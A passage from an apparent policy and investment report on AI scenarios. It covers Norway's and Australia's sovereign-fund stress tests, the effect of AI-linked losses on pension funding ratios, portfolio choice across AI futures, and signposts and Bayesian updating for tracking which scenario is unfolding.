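Most of this loss would come from companies that few people think of as AI companies. *NBIM quantifies the portfolio threat of economic fragmentation*, a trade press article, values the fund at $2.2 trillion and its shares in the seven largest American technology companies at $261 billion. If all seven became worthless and nothing else changed, the fund would lose about 12%. A 35% loss requires a general stock market crash, so the result depends more on how far losses are assumed to spread to other companies than on the fund's exact holdings of AI shares.

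### How much depends on interest rates

Without the gain on bonds, the fund would lose 38% in the AI correction instead of 35%, which would make that scenario the worst of the four. The managers report the largest loss, 37% or 7,799 billion kroner, for "Fragmented world", in which countries impose sweeping tariffs, retaliate against one another and restrict foreign investment. Shares fall less in "Fragmented world", by 49%, but inflation stays high and bonds lose 5%, so nothing offsets the losses on shares. If bonds gained less than about 4% in the AI correction, it would produce the larger loss.

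A 10% gain for bonds is generous by historical standards. The managers also calculate how the current portfolio would have fared in 15 past episodes. Bonds do best in the last nine months of the dot-com crash, when they gain 6.9%. They gain only 0.9% in the 2008 financial crisis, while shares lose 40.9%, and they lose 14.4% when interest rates rise in 2022, while shares lose 21.5%. None of these episodes lasted longer than ten months, and bonds might gain more over several years. Still, a fund that copies the method should also test a case in which bonds gain nothing.

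The Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) assumes the opposite about interest rates. In its scenario, geopolitical conflict disrupts trade, energy prices rise and computer components run short. AI becomes more expensive to use, new models take longer to develop, and the expected productivity gains come slowly. Investors also mark down software companies that AI might displace. Shares in British technology companies fall by 50%, but inflation peaks at 7%, so the central bank raises its interest rate to 7% rather than cutting it.

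AI therefore disappoints in both exercises, but a fund's bonds gain in one and lose in the other. Which result is more plausible depends on why AI disappoints. If customers don't find it useful enough, demand weakens and central banks can cut interest rates. If a war or trade dispute stops the supply of chips, central banks may have to fight inflation before they can cut rates. Without those cuts, shares would also fall further, because lower rates support their prices. In the invented figures, shares would lose 62% rather than 53% if the bond yield stayed at 4%.

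### Why the estimated loss doubled in a year

A year earlier, the end-2024 edition of Norges Bank Investment Management's *Stress testing* estimated that an AI correction would reduce the fund's value by only 18%. In that scenario, shares fall by 29%, bonds gain 9% and real assets lose 7%, for a total loss of 3,550 billion kroner on a portfolio of 19,755 billion.

The fund had grown by the end of 2025, but nearly all of the increase in the estimated loss comes from a harsher scenario. With the share losses of the earlier test, the larger portfolio would have lost about 4,300 billion kroner instead of 7,888 billion. The managers explain that they assumed a wider crash because AI spending had become larger and more concentrated, and the stock market depended more heavily on a few companies.

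The earlier edition gives more detail, and some of it is hard to explain. The managers say they focused on the market's concentration in AI shares, yet small companies in rich countries lose more (35%) than large ones (31%). Corporate bonds gain 10%, almost as much as long-term government bonds, although lenders usually charge companies more in a crash. The reason for the bond gain also changed between the two tests. At the end of 2024 it was that investors would seek safety in government bonds, and a year later the managers assumed central banks would cut rates.

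Journalists and specialists still quote the old figure. In DW's *Norway wealth fund sounds alarm on AI stock market bubble* (August 2026), the sovereign wealth fund specialist Javier Capape says the fund's own stress test shows a loss of around 18%. That was the end-2024 result, and the managers had already replaced it with 35%. In a 2026 letter to the Norwegian finance ministry, Norges Bank confirms that the two figures belong to the 2024 and 2025 scenarios. The two tests are easy to confuse because the caption on the newer results also gives the date as 31 December 2024. DW also converts the 18% into €432 billion, apparently mixing up currencies, since 18% of the $2.4 trillion fund is $432 billion, or about €373 billion. At 35%, the loss would be about $840 billion.

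The next estimate could be higher again. The fund made a record profit of 1,753 billion kroner in the first half of 2026, helped by AI chip shares. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report July 2026* (2026) attributes part of the rise in AI share prices to good earnings news, but finds that valuations have become more stretched on some measures.

### Including the pensions a fund owes

For the Norwegian fund, the calculation can end with the loss on its assets, because the fund doesn't owe anyone a particular pension. (The government does rely on it for roughly a quarter of the national budget, so if the fund were 35% smaller and ministers kept drawing the same percentage, they would have to find about 9% of the budget elsewhere.) A pension fund also has to calculate the change in the present value of the pensions it has promised, which can matter more than the loss on its investments.

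A hypothetical pension fund has assets of 100 and liabilities of 100, so its funding ratio is 100%. It holds 60 in shares and 40 in bonds. The bonds and the liabilities both have a duration of 15 years, so each behaves like a single payment due in 15 years. If interest rates fall by one percentage point, the present value of that payment rises by about 16%, because e^0.15 ≈ 1.16. If rates rise by two points, it falls by about 26%, because e^−0.30 ≈ 0.74.

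The trustees test two scenarios. In the first, an AI correction, shares fall by 53% and interest rates fall by one point. In the second, AI succeeds quickly and interest rates rise by two points, but dividend growth rises by only 1.25 points, perhaps because unlisted companies and customers receive most of the gains. With the earlier starting figures, the required return minus growth rises from 3% to 3.75%, so shares fall by 20%.

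| | Today | AI correction | Fast success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 60 | 28.2 | 48.0 |
| Bonds | 40 | 46.5 | 29.6 |
| **Assets** | 100 | 74.7 | 77.6 |
| **Liabilities** | 100 | 116.2 | 74.1 |
| **Funding ratio** | 100% | 64% | 105% |

The fund loses about a quarter of its assets in one scenario and a little less in the other. A sovereign wealth fund would regard these as similar setbacks. The pension fund is in serious trouble after the AI correction, with 64% of the assets it needs, but is slightly better off after the fast success because its pensions have become much cheaper to finance.

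The cut in interest rates that reduces Norway's losses worsens the pension fund's position. If rates hadn't changed in the AI correction, the funding ratio would have been 68%. The cut adds 6.5 to the value of the bonds but 16.2 to the liabilities, because the fund holds only 40 in bonds against pensions worth 100.

Advisers to real pension funds find similar results. The pensions firm Cardano publishes scenarios for its clients, though these aren't specifically about AI. In the worst scenario, a stock market crash combined with interest rates of 0.5% reduces the funding ratio to 73%, according to the pensions magazine IPE.

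The 105% could be too high, because the trustees assumed that the pensions themselves wouldn't change. Many pensions rise with wages, at least until the member retires. If fast AI progress raises wage growth by one percentage point a year for 15 years, the liabilities become 16% larger and the funding ratio falls to about 90%. If it raises wage growth by two points, as much as it raises the interest rate, the liabilities return to 100, which cancels the benefit of higher interest rates, and the ratio falls to 78%. AI could also hold wages down, which would make these pensions cheaper but also reduce contributions.

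AI might also help people live longer. Suppose new treatments lead the fund to pay each pension for 22 years instead of 20. At an interest rate of 5%, the two extra years add only about 6% to the liabilities, because those payments come last and the trustees discount them the most. That alone would reduce the ratio from 105% to 99%. Together with one point of extra wage growth, it would reduce the ratio to about 85%.

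Unlike a sovereign wealth fund, the pension fund therefore needs forecasts of wages and lifespans. Trustees who apply the Norwegian percentages only to their assets will probably misjudge which AI scenario is dangerous for their members.

### What the Norwegian scenarios leave out

The managers aim to capture extreme outcomes over the "short to medium-term", which the previous edition defined as up to five years. That suits a market crash, but the managers of a fund that exists for decades also need to know what follows. A fund that loses 35% needs a gain of 54% to recover, which would take 11 years at an assumed return of 4% a year above inflation. Norges Bank notes that the American stock market was also highly concentrated in the late 1960s and the early 2000s, and that about a decade of weak returns followed each peak, but cautions that two episodes are too few to predict the next one.

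Long-term investors have to distinguish a fall in price from a permanent loss of earnings. Norges Bank considers permanent loss the most relevant financial risk for them. The AI correction includes some of each, since expected cash flows may never recover but the equity risk premium could fall again within a few years. The managers don't publish the split. In the invented version, if growth stayed at 3%, the equity risk premium returned to 4% and the bond yield recovered to 3.5%, shares would still be 33% below their starting price. This is because the required return would be 7.5%, which is 4.5 points above growth, compared with 3 points at the start.

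All four Norwegian scenarios are also bad for the fund from the start, which is normal for a stress test. None covers a case where AI succeeds quickly but harms the fund in another way. In the invented case above, the Norwegian fund would lose 20% on its shares and about 13% on its bonds, if the bonds have a duration of 7. With real assets unchanged, the total loss would be about 17%, close to the 18% that the managers once estimated for an AI failure.

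Political decisions could add to that loss. Norges Bank's letter cites an expert council's warning that, in the most extreme case, foreign governments could tax the fund more heavily, regulate it or even confiscate its assets. A government that was losing income tax revenue because of AI might well seek revenue from foreign shareholders.

The managers' selection rule doesn't clearly justify this gap. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave rapid AI progress a 14% chance by 2030, which is not negligible. The managers also included the harvest scenario partly to highlight how environmental change can affect markets, so they don't choose on probability and severity alone. Norges Bank writes that open communication about risk helps people understand that large falls may occur, and so helps the fund keep to its strategy. This reason for publishing the scenarios is a likelier explanation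 for the gap, since a crash serves it better than a complicated success does.

### What supervisors have tested

No pension supervisor discussed here has published a stress test with AI as the main shock. The British exercise comes closest, because pension funds are among the 46 banks, insurers and investors that volunteered for it. But AI is only one part of its scenario, and the Bank of England will not publish the final report until 2027. Officials are considering turmoil caused by AI for the next exercise but have not decided, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). One of their concerns is that trading agents could all react to a shock in the same way, which could make a crash faster than the Norwegian method allows for.

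Singapore's central bank tested how banks would cope with a downturn in AI-led global growth during tensions in the Middle East, and found that they had enough capital, according to Xinhua's *Singapore's central bank flags AI investment pullback as key financial stability risk* (2026). It also found that most companies could withstand a fall in AI valuations. The tests covered households too, but not pension funds.

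The European pensions supervisor, EIOPA, tested 156 pension funds against large movements in interest rates and markets caused by geopolitical tensions. Pensioenfederatie's *Stresstest EIOPA en DNB* reports that the funds could restore their supply of ready cash. This result doesn't show whether they could still afford their pensions after an AI crash.

Van der Jagt (2025), an analyst at the Dutch central bank, found in *Risico’s voor financiële instellingen door de blootstelling aan techaandelen* that Dutch pension funds had almost 43% of their share portfolios in technology companies in July 2025, up 17 percentage points since January 2020. These holdings equalled 8% of the funds' balance sheets, so if technology shares halved in value, the funds would directly lose about 4% of their total assets. As in Norway, the loss would be much larger only if the crash spread beyond technology shares.

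Britain's Pensions Regulator leaves the calculation to trustees. Its October 2026 guidance, described in Actuarial Post's *TPR guidance on “hidden” AI risks in pension portfolios*, tells them to add up their direct and indirect exposure to AI and test the whole portfolio under severe but plausible conditions. It also tells them to check whether diversification would still protect them if assets that usually move separately fell together, as shares and bonds do in the hypothetical case of fast AI success.

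## Choosing a portfolio for several AI futures

No type of asset is safe in every AI future. Shares could lose half their value if AI disappoints, and shares and bonds could fall together if it succeeds quickly. Australia's sovereign wealth fund, the Future Fund, addressed this problem in August 2026 in a nine-page paper, *Portfolio Resilience: AI*. The fund aims for a mixture of assets that can cope with several outcomes, rather than trying to predict how AI will develop.

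### Four layers and four scenarios

Australia's Future Fund divides the AI industry into four layers: hardware (mainly chips), infrastructure (including data centres, power stations and electricity grids), platforms (the developers of leading models and the largest cloud computing companies) and applications (the software that customers use). The fund's paper considers each layer under four macroeconomic scenarios, including "Ruptures" and "Divided World", according to VanEck's *What Australia's Future Fund gets right about AI* (2026). VanEck sells exchange-traded funds and recommends nine of its own in the article, so its description of the paper is more useful than its investment advice.

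A fund can check whether a holding would still do well in each of the 16 combinations of four layers and four scenarios. Chip foundries, for example, have few competitors and are very hard to copy. But if the world split into rival blocs, a foundry could lose its foreign customers. The Future Fund mentions the difficulty of choosing between regions, and also asks whether quantum computers might make some foundries obsolete. Electricity networks are less exposed to a change of technology, because data centres need power whichever company's chips they use.

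Talwani (2026), in *Future Fund looks beyond AI winners to hedge risk*, describes this spread as a hedge. Owning all four layers protects a fund against backing the wrong AI company, but gives much less protection if AI as a whole disappoints, because chip makers and data-centre builders depend on orders from the same few platform companies. VanEck's *The Future Fund’s playbook for AI and what it means for investors* puts those companies' investment at $765 billion in 2026. If they cut it by a third, their suppliers would lose about $255 billion of orders in a year. Some application companies might gain from cheaper computing, but most of a fund's protection against an AI crash has to come from assets outside the four layers.

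A fund that copies the grid should also vary its assumptions about AI. A divided world could have fast or slow AI progress, and the profits could go to listed companies or to somebody else.

### Which holdings changed

The AI paper is the fifth in a series that began in 2021, and most of the changes to the portfolio came before it. Future Fund's *The Death of Traditional Portfolio Construction?* (2022) argues that war, deglobalisation, inflation and rising interest rates challenge the assumptions investors had relied on for thirty years. In June 2024 the fund concluded that investors could no longer count on government bonds to offset losses on shares (Nath, 2024, *Future Fund warns era of govt bonds to diversify equity-related risk*).

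In the fourth paper, from November 2025, the fund prepares for more frequent and more intense shocks. Capital Brief's *Future Fund pivots to ‘resilience’ against backdrop of ‘permacrisis’* reports that the fund uses several long-run scenarios alongside others that cover three years. Both horizons are useful because a half-built data centre might look excellent over 15 years but be a serious problem in a three-year crisis, when the fund needs cash and can't find a buyer.

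The changes in holdings are easier to trace than the reasoning behind each one. Future Fund's *Annual highlights* for 2023–24 reports about $190 billion of changes over three years, in a fund then worth $233 billion. The total may count some money more than once, so the share of the portfolio that is new may be less than four-fifths. The following year's *Annual highlights* records less passive management, less reliance on interest rates, and more currencies, commodities and alternative assets. The fund also invested in CDC, which runs data centres, and Transgrid, which runs electricity lines. *Future Fund goes on the defensive with gold and active funds* (Preston, 2025) reports that the fund was moving further towards gold and active managers in November 2025.

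The fund explained most of these moves by inflation and geopolitics, so the AI paper seems to give a new reason for much of the existing portfolio rather than a plan to rebuild it. The fund made its best-known AI investment even earlier, in 2017, when it bought a stake in the data and AI company Databricks. Investors then valued the company at $940 million. By September 2025 they valued it at $100 billion, and the fund's stake was worth well over $1 billion, according to ShareCafe. That is probably still less than 1% of the fund, so a few successful private stakes can't replace a decision about the rest of the portfolio.

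### The total portfolio approach

Under a traditional strategic asset allocation, the board decides how much to invest in each type of asset, and a separate team for each type tries to beat its benchmark. Under the total portfolio approach, managers judge every investment by what it adds to the risk and return of the whole fund, and all types of asset compete for the same money. The Future Fund, Canada's CPP Investments, Singapore's GIC and New Zealand's NZ Super all use this approach.

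AI is a good reason to use the approach because it cuts across the usual categories. In an invented fund, four teams might report the following holdings:

| Type of asset | Share of the fund | Part that depends on AI | AI exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed shares | 60% | 35% | 21.0% |
| Private companies | 15% | 40% | 6.0% |
| Infrastructure | 10% | 30% | 3.0% |
| Bonds and loans | 15% | 10% | 1.5% |
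| **Total** | 100% | | **31.5%** |

The infrastructure team has put only 3% of the fund into data centres, but the fund would lose almost 16% if everything it holds that depends on AI halved in value. Suppose the team wants to buy another data centre worth 2% of the fund. In a traditional fund, it would compare the data centre with a toll road or an airport, and the share team would keep its existing holdings. With a total portfolio approach, the fund could sell AI shares worth 2% of the fund to make room, or decide not to buy the data centre because it already had enough exposure to AI.

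CPP Investments and GIC face this problem. In October 2024 they agreed with the data-centre company Equinix to raise more than $15 billion for new American data centres, whose likely customers include companies in every global share index.

Ben Samild, a former chief investment officer of the Future Fund, made a similar point about inflation. There is "no one magic contract" that protects against it, he said in InvestorDaily's *How $100bn in changes are reshaping Future Fund’s investment strategy*, so the fund measures its vulnerability across the total portfolio. The measurement is less exact for AI because the third column of the table is mostly judgement. One analyst might count a cloud computing company as entirely dependent on AI, and another might count it as one-third dependent. The approach also gives a small central team a great deal of power, and if that team is wrong about AI,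 the mistake affects every part of the fund.

### An invented choice between three portfolios

Suppose a board has to choose one of three portfolios for the next 20 years. The first is a global share index. The second is a diversified mixture of shares, infrastructure, private companies, commodities and some bonds, and the third is government bonds alone. The board considers four futures. AI raises growth sharply in two of them, but in only one do listed companies keep much of the gain. These are the invented annual returns after inflation:

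| Portfolio | Correction | Steady growth | Fast growth, listed firms gain | Fast growth, others gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share index | −3% | 6% | 14% | 1% |
| Diversified | 1% | 5% | 9% | 2% |
| Bonds | 2% | 2% | −2% | −1% |

The diversified portfolio has the best worst case, a return of 1% a year. Bonds beat it only in the correction, and only by one point, so the serious choice is between the index and the diversified portfolio. Both have a largest regret of 5 points a year, so the regret rule doesn't favor either one.

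Expected return depends on the probabilities. Compared with the diversified portfolio, the index loses 4 points a year in the correction, gains 1 with steady growth, gains 5 if listed firms benefit from fast growth, and loses 1 if others do. Let *p* be the chance of fast growth that benefits listed firms, and suppose the other three futures are equally likely. Across those three, the index trails by an average of 4/3 points. The two portfolios have the same expected return when:

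**5p = 4/3 × (1 − p)**

This gives *p* = 4/19, or about 21%. Above that, the index has the higher expected return.

The 21% threshold isn't a general rule, because it assumes that the other three futures are equally likely, and they probably aren't. If the chance of a correction is 10%, steady growth 60% and each kind of fast growth 15%, the index leads by 0.8 points a year, even though the chance of its best future is below 21%. If the chances are 40%, 20%, 25% and 15%, in the order of the table, the index trails by 0.3 points a year, even though the chance of its best future is above 21%. The index loses almost as much in a correction as it gains in its best future, so the board needs to estimate the chance of both.

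Averaging annual returns also leaves out the effect of compounding. Over 20 years of fast growth that benefits listed firms, $100 in the index grows to $1,374, compared with $560 in the diversified portfolio. In the correction, the index shrinks to $54, while the diversified portfolio grows to $122. If the board cares only about the expected final amount, the index is the better choice whenever fast growth that benefits listed firms has more than about a 2% chance, because the index gains so much in that future.

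Few boards should reason that way, because extra money matters less to a fund that is already rich. γ in the earlier interest rate equation measures this effect. If γ is 1, the index is worth choosing only if its best future has at least a 23% chance of happening. If γ is 2, that threshold rises to 78%.

How much a board values very large gains can therefore matter more than its AI timeline. A fund that owes fixed pensions gains little from growing to fourteen times its original size, but may have to cut pensions if it loses half its money. A sovereign wealth fund without fixed obligations can use the extra money, so it has more reason to hold the index.

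### An index full of AI companies

A fund that tracks a share index can become more exposed to AI without deciding to, because most indices weight each company by its market value. Suppose AI companies make up 30% of an index. If they double in value while the others stay the same, they make up 60/130, or 46%. If they then halve in value, the index falls by 23%, compared with 15% if they had halved at the start.

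In its August paper, the Future Fund asks "how long are investors willing to take on risk concentration" to own the biggest influence on share prices. So far, the fund has left the concentration alone. According to VanEck, Samild said in September 2025 that it "isn't one we've tried to mess around with", because leaving the index requires a view on which AI companies will win, and the fund wasn't yet comfortable taking one.

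That explanation is only partly convincing, because a fund could limit each company to, say, 2% of its equity portfolio without knowing which will win. But it would still be betting that the largest companies won't keep outperforming the rest, and investors who made that bet over the past few years lost out badly. The risk of that bet is a more persuasive reason for Samild's caution than the difficulty of picking winners.

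Simple fixes can also address the wrong risk. VanEck suggests an Australian fund that holds equal amounts of every company and is about 2.5 times as diversified as the usual Australian index. Banks and miners dominate that index, so equal weighting does almost nothing to reduce a global portfolio's concentration in American technology companies. VanEck's chip fund holds 37 companies and caps each at 8%, which limits the damage if one company does badly, but all 37 could fall together if data-centre orders collapsed.

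NZ Super took a different approach in its five-yearly review of its Reference Portfolio, a simple benchmark that sets the fund's overall level of risk. The review was completed in 2026. Guardians of New Zealand Superannuation's *Guardians of NZ Super releases 2026 Annual Report* (2026) explains that the fund considers global shares overvalued. The fund still kept 80% of the benchmark in shares and 20% in bonds, and lowered its expected long-term return.

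So NZ Super changed its forecast but kept the same level of risk. That is defensible for a fund that can wait decades, since prices can stay too high for years and an investor who sells early may never buy back in. But if shares fell by 53%, as in Norway's AI correction scenario, the fund would lose 42% of its value with 80% in shares, before any gain or loss on bonds.

### Cash, benchmarks and the law

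Data centres and private companies are slow to sell, especially in a crash. Suppose a fund has 60 in shares, 20 in bonds and 20 in private assets. Shares fall by 53% to 28.2, while the private assets keep their old valuations. The fund is now worth 68.2, and private assets make up 29% of it instead of 20%. To get back to 20%, it would have to sell about 6.4 of private assets when buyers are scarce. If it can wait, it avoids selling at a loss, but it has to pay pensions and meet its commitments to private investment managers from shares and bonds now worth 48.2 instead of 80.

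The Future Fund can hold more of these assets because the Australian government has postponed withdrawals until at least 2032–33. The fund says it would otherwise have had to adopt a shorter-term strategy. A government that decides when to take money from a sovereign fund therefore also decides how much the fund can put into assets like data centres.

Building data centres is risky even when demand for AI is strong. Local opposition cancelled or delayed an estimated $156 billion of projects in 2025 and another $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Global X, another seller of exchange-traded funds. Global X considers this good for existing infrastructure because it keeps capacity scarce. Scarcity may benefit investors who own finished data centres with power, but not those who have paid for land and are waiting for a permit.

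Private assets can also look safer than they are, because they aren't traded daily and their valuations change slowly. In the invented example, if the diversified portfolio's true return in the correction is −1% rather than 1%, the index becomes the better choice once its best future has a probability above about 12%, down from 21%. A board that relies on smooth past valuations will probably overestimate how much protection it is buying.

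A fund that leaves the index also risks falling behind its benchmark. If listed AI companies then do extremely well, its portfolio will be about 13% behind after three years. With steady growth, it will fall behind by one percentage point a year. These two futures are the best ones for most savers, but in both the trustees will appear to have made a mistake, and they may have to explain their decision every year until a correction comes. If none comes, nobody can tell whether the decision was prudent or wrong.

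The law gives limited guidance on this choice. Australian law requires the Future Fund's board to maximise long-term returns, consistent with best practice for institutional investment, as the Department of Finance's *Future Fund Investment Issues* explains. If "maximise returns" meant expected money after 20 years, the board in the invented example would have to hold the index even if the future in which the index does best had only a 3% chance. The reference to best practice allows a more cautious reading, and the board's diversified portfolio suggests that it reads the law that way.

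The Future Fund's duty to maximise returns restricts what it can do for Australia. Under its mandate, the board must consider national priorities where possible, but in its *Statement of Intent* (2024) the board puts this second to its primary role of maximising returns. The fund can buy an Australian data centre because it expects a good return, and the country may benefit too, but it shouldn't accept a poor return to help build a national AI industry.

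Pension trustees have to act for their members, whose needs differ from fund to fund. Actuarial Post reports that Britain's Pensions Regulator expects trustees to question their advisers and investment managers about AI and to take "proportionate action". This expectation doesn't settle whether they should stay in the index, but a trustee who has never asked how much of the fund depends on AI would have trouble defending either choice.

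### Members whose wages also depend on AI

A pension is most valuable to members whose other income has fallen. *Recent AI developments*, by the British pensions adviser Hymans Robertson, lists labour-market changes among AI's implications for pension schemes. Andrew Chen's idea of holding AI shares as insurance applies here, but the shares would add to members' losses if they fell at the same time as wages.

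Suppose an accounts clerk earns $60,000, contributes 10% of it to her pension and has $150,000 in the account. AI cuts her pay by 20%, which lowers her income by $12,000 a year and her contributions by $1,200. If listed companies gain from fast growth, the index earns her $21,000 in the first year, $7,500 more than the diversified portfolio. If others gain, the index earns $1,500, half as much as the diversified portfolio. AI shares therefore protect her only if the companies she can invest in profit from AI. Even then, she can't use the gains to pay her rent, because she can't withdraw the money until she retires.

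Unlike the clerks' fund, which has a reason to hold more AI shares than the index does, a software company's pension fund could have a reason to hold fewer. An AI correction might cost its members their jobs, reduce the value of their shares and weaken the employer that has to cover any shortfall, all in the same year. But AI is also getting very good at writing software, so the fund has to consider the opposite danger, that AI companies thrive and its members are no longer needed.

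The same reasoning applies to a country. The Future Fund's paper suggests that the spread of AI will increase demand for Australian minerals and energy. If so, Australian jobs and tax receipts will benefit without any help from the fund. VanEck uses this prediction to recommend Australian shares, but a fund that wants to protect Australians from AI's effects would do better to invest abroad, particularly in companies that would profit if Australian office workers lost their jobs.

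### Whether to leave the index

The best argument for the index is that investors don't need to know which companies will win. When a small listed company becomes a giant, the index automatically holds more of it, at almost no cost. A diversified portfolio needs expensive managers, and if they cost half a percentage point a year more than the invented figures allow for, the index needs only a 13% chance of its best future to be the better choice. Forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI's capabilities, so a fund that sells AI shares because progress seems too good to last would repeat that mistake.

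Active managers can earn their fees, though. By its own account, NZ Super has made $22.59 billion more since it began than a passive investor with a similar appetite for risk would have, but it finished 0.10 percentage points behind its benchmark in the year to June 2026. It returned 14.17% that year, while the Future Fund, which has a very different mix of investments, returned 14.8%, according to *Future Fund delivers 14.8% return; CEO to step down* (Shperlik, 2026). We can't tell which approach is better from a single good year for share prices.

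Concern about who will receive the gains from AI is a stronger reason to leave the index than doubt about AI itself. The index gives a board no protection if unlisted companies, customers and governments receive most of the gains. A fund as large as the Future Fund can buy some private stakes, but a small pension fund usually can't buy the best ones on good terms.

Boards can combine the two options. With a quarter of its money in the index and the rest in the diversified portfolio, the invented fund would earn 0%, 5.25%, 10.25% and 1.75% in the four futures. It would avoid a loss after inflation even in the correction and keep most of the gain from fast growth. A fund that can tolerate some loss could hold more of the index.

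The order of events also matters. Cambridge Associates' *Navigating the AI Revolution* (2025) repeats the saying that people overestimate a new technology in the short term and underestimate it in the long term. The first half of the saying has not fit AI's capabilities well so far, but share prices could still follow the pattern. Suppose five years of the correction come first, followed by 15 years of fast growth that benefits listed firms. A fund that holds the index for all 20 years turns $100 into $613, and one that holds the diversified portfolio ends with $383. A fund that reacts to the correction by switching from the index to the diversified portfolio after five years ends with $313.

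Trustees should therefore hold only as much of the index as they and their successors could keep through a crash. For many pension funds, that is probably less than the expected return alone would justify.

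## Monitoring, revising and evaluating the scenarios

A ministry that has chosen a staged programme, or a fund that has chosen how much of the index to hold, still has to decide what would make it change course. In November 2026 a mathematician and Anthropic's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, as saying that people had named this proof as a warning sign decades in advance. A ministry or fund could do little with the news unless it had already decided how such a proof would change its plans.

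### Choosing signposts

A signpost is an observable measure, chosen in advance, that helps show which scenario is unfolding. The Government Office for Science asks policymakers how they would know which of its scenarios they were moving towards and what they would need to measure, but leaves the answers to them.

A signpost is useful for telling scenarios apart only if its value differs between them. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score, so a finance ministry needs another signpost to distinguish them, such as how long open-weight models take to match the best closed one. That delay is about three months now and about 18 months in Transformation Economy, while in Augmented Growth open models have partly closed the gap in ability. A one-year delay in 2028 would therefore be evidence for Transformation Economy.

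The signpost must also change early enough for someone to act. Suppose a ministry gets its employment figures three months late, then needs nine months to agree a budget and another 18 to train people. The signpost has to change 30 months before the ministry needs the trained workers. The unemployment rate would probably rise too late. Vacancies for junior staff might fall sooner, since in Transformation Economy entry-level recruitment collapses while demand for experienced people holds up.

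Finally, a decision has to depend on the indicator. If a minister would do the same thing whether technology companies invested $500 billion or $900 billion, officials don't need to report the figure every month.

Choosing signposts in advance also prevents planners from picking whichever news suits them. Yudkowsky points out that after earlier AI proofs, people could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. That doubt is much weaker for a problem that people had named beforehand.

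These measures would make a reasonable starting set. The last column gives suggested readings, and each planner would need to set exact thresholds.

| Area | Measure | Latest value | Change to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Speed of AI progress at Anthropic, estimated by METR | About twice the historical rate (October 2026) | A further rise favours acceleration |
| Access | Delay before open-weight models catch up | About 3 months | More than a year favours Transformation Economy |
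| Adoption | UK firms that use AI | About 1 in 4 (2026) | Half well before 2030 counts against Slow Burn |
| Labour | Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed US occupations, relative to others | Down 13% in one study | A similar fall among older workers favours high displacement |
| Finance | Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Over $100 billion (July 2026) | A fall favours a correction |
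| Finance | Ten-year US real yield | 2.91% (2 December 2026) | Little on its own, because government borrowing also moves it |

METR's measure of task length isn't in the table because the leading models now exceed the range it can measure. A ministry could instead test models each year on samples of its own work, such as real payroll files.

The adoption figure needs a careful definition. In Slow Burn, a small proportion of firms have successfully integrated AI by 2030, compared with a sizeable minority in Open Frontier and around half in Augmented Growth. One firm in four using AI might already count as a sizeable minority. But fewer than a third of employees at those firms use it, and using a chatbot isn't the same as integrating AI into the business. Unless officials agree on a definition first, they could use the same survey to argue for either of the two slow scenarios, Slow Burn or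 Open Frontier.

Scenario planners should also measure how much AI systems are allowed to do without supervision. The UK's AI Security Institute examined more than 1,000 public interfaces through which AI systems reach outside tools, and sorted them into five levels of autonomy. In finance, it found that new interfaces increasingly let AI transfer assets and trade instead of only reading data. The level of autonomy is more relevant to jobs than the number of users, although an interface's existence doesn't show how many firms use it.

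Other scenario sets need different signposts. The Centre for Future Generations tracks the availability of computing power and competition between organisations across all its scenarios, which suits those about a race between developers. All of these measures could miss a new kind of AI that needs much less computing power. CETaS, a UK research centre, examined 15 alternative approaches to building AI and recommended that the government monitor them through a permanent assessment team, according to Think Digital Partners' *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race* (2026). This advice matters most if progress appears to stall, because officials might then stop monitoring AI.

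### Updating without counting twice

Suppose a fund gives accelerating AI progress a 20% chance. It decides to watch whether AI companies' revenue doubles within a year, and estimates that this has a 70% chance if progress accelerates and a 20% chance otherwise. Out of 100 possible futures, progress accelerates in 20, and revenue doubles in 14 of those. It also doubles in 16 of the other 80. If the fund sees revenue double, the chance of acceleration is therefore:

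**14 / (14 + 16) ≈ 47%**

If revenue doesn't double, the chance falls to 6/70, or about 9%. A good signpost should change the fund's estimate whichever result occurs, as this one does.

The 70% and 20% are judgements, so the fund should write them down before the revenue figures arrive. The 20% is easy to set too low. If a speculative boom could also make revenue double, so that the chance of doubling without acceleration is really 40%, a doubling raises the fund's estimate of acceleration only to 30%.

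Suppose the fund also sees orders for AI chips double, and gives this sign the same probabilities as the first, 70% with acceleration and 20% without it. If it treats the two signs as independent, its estimate rises from 47% to 75%. But AI companies spend much of their revenue on chips, so orders would probably have risen anyway. Once revenue has doubled, chip orders might have an 80% chance of doubling with acceleration and a 60% chance without it, in which case the estimate rises only to 54%. For each new sign, the fund should ask how likely it would be with and without acceleration, given everything the fund has already seen.

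Forecasters had trouble revising their predictions in November, when a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was announced. Mowshowitz reports that the Metaculus forecast for a proof was about 2035 just before the announcement and in the 2040s as recently as July, though many participants rarely update theirs. Claude itself had put the chance of a proof within 40 days at 0.05%. Afterwards, traders on a prediction market raised the estimated chance that someone would settle P versus NP, another famous problem, before 2028 from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but calls the jump an overreaction.

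### Triggers and adaptive pathways

An adaptive pathway is a plan in which planners prepare a step in advance and take it when a signpost reaches a stated value, called the trigger. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), by Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, describes how to build one. Planners identify the conditions under which the current policy would stop meeting its goal, list possible replacements, and set the trigger early enough to have a replacement in place before those conditions occur.

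A well-known example is the Thames Estuary 2100 plan for London's flood defences, under which the Environment Agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level. The agency expects to decide around 2040 how to replace or improve the Thames Barrier by about 2070, and can move those dates if the sea rises faster or more slowly than expected. This let it start work without settling on one forecast for 2100.

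Governments have much less time to respond to AI than to sea-level rise. The sea rises by millimetres a year, while the length of software task that AI can complete went from minutes to half a day in about two years. A government therefore has to prepare more in advance, for example by passing the law that permits a larger programme and signing contracts with colleges.

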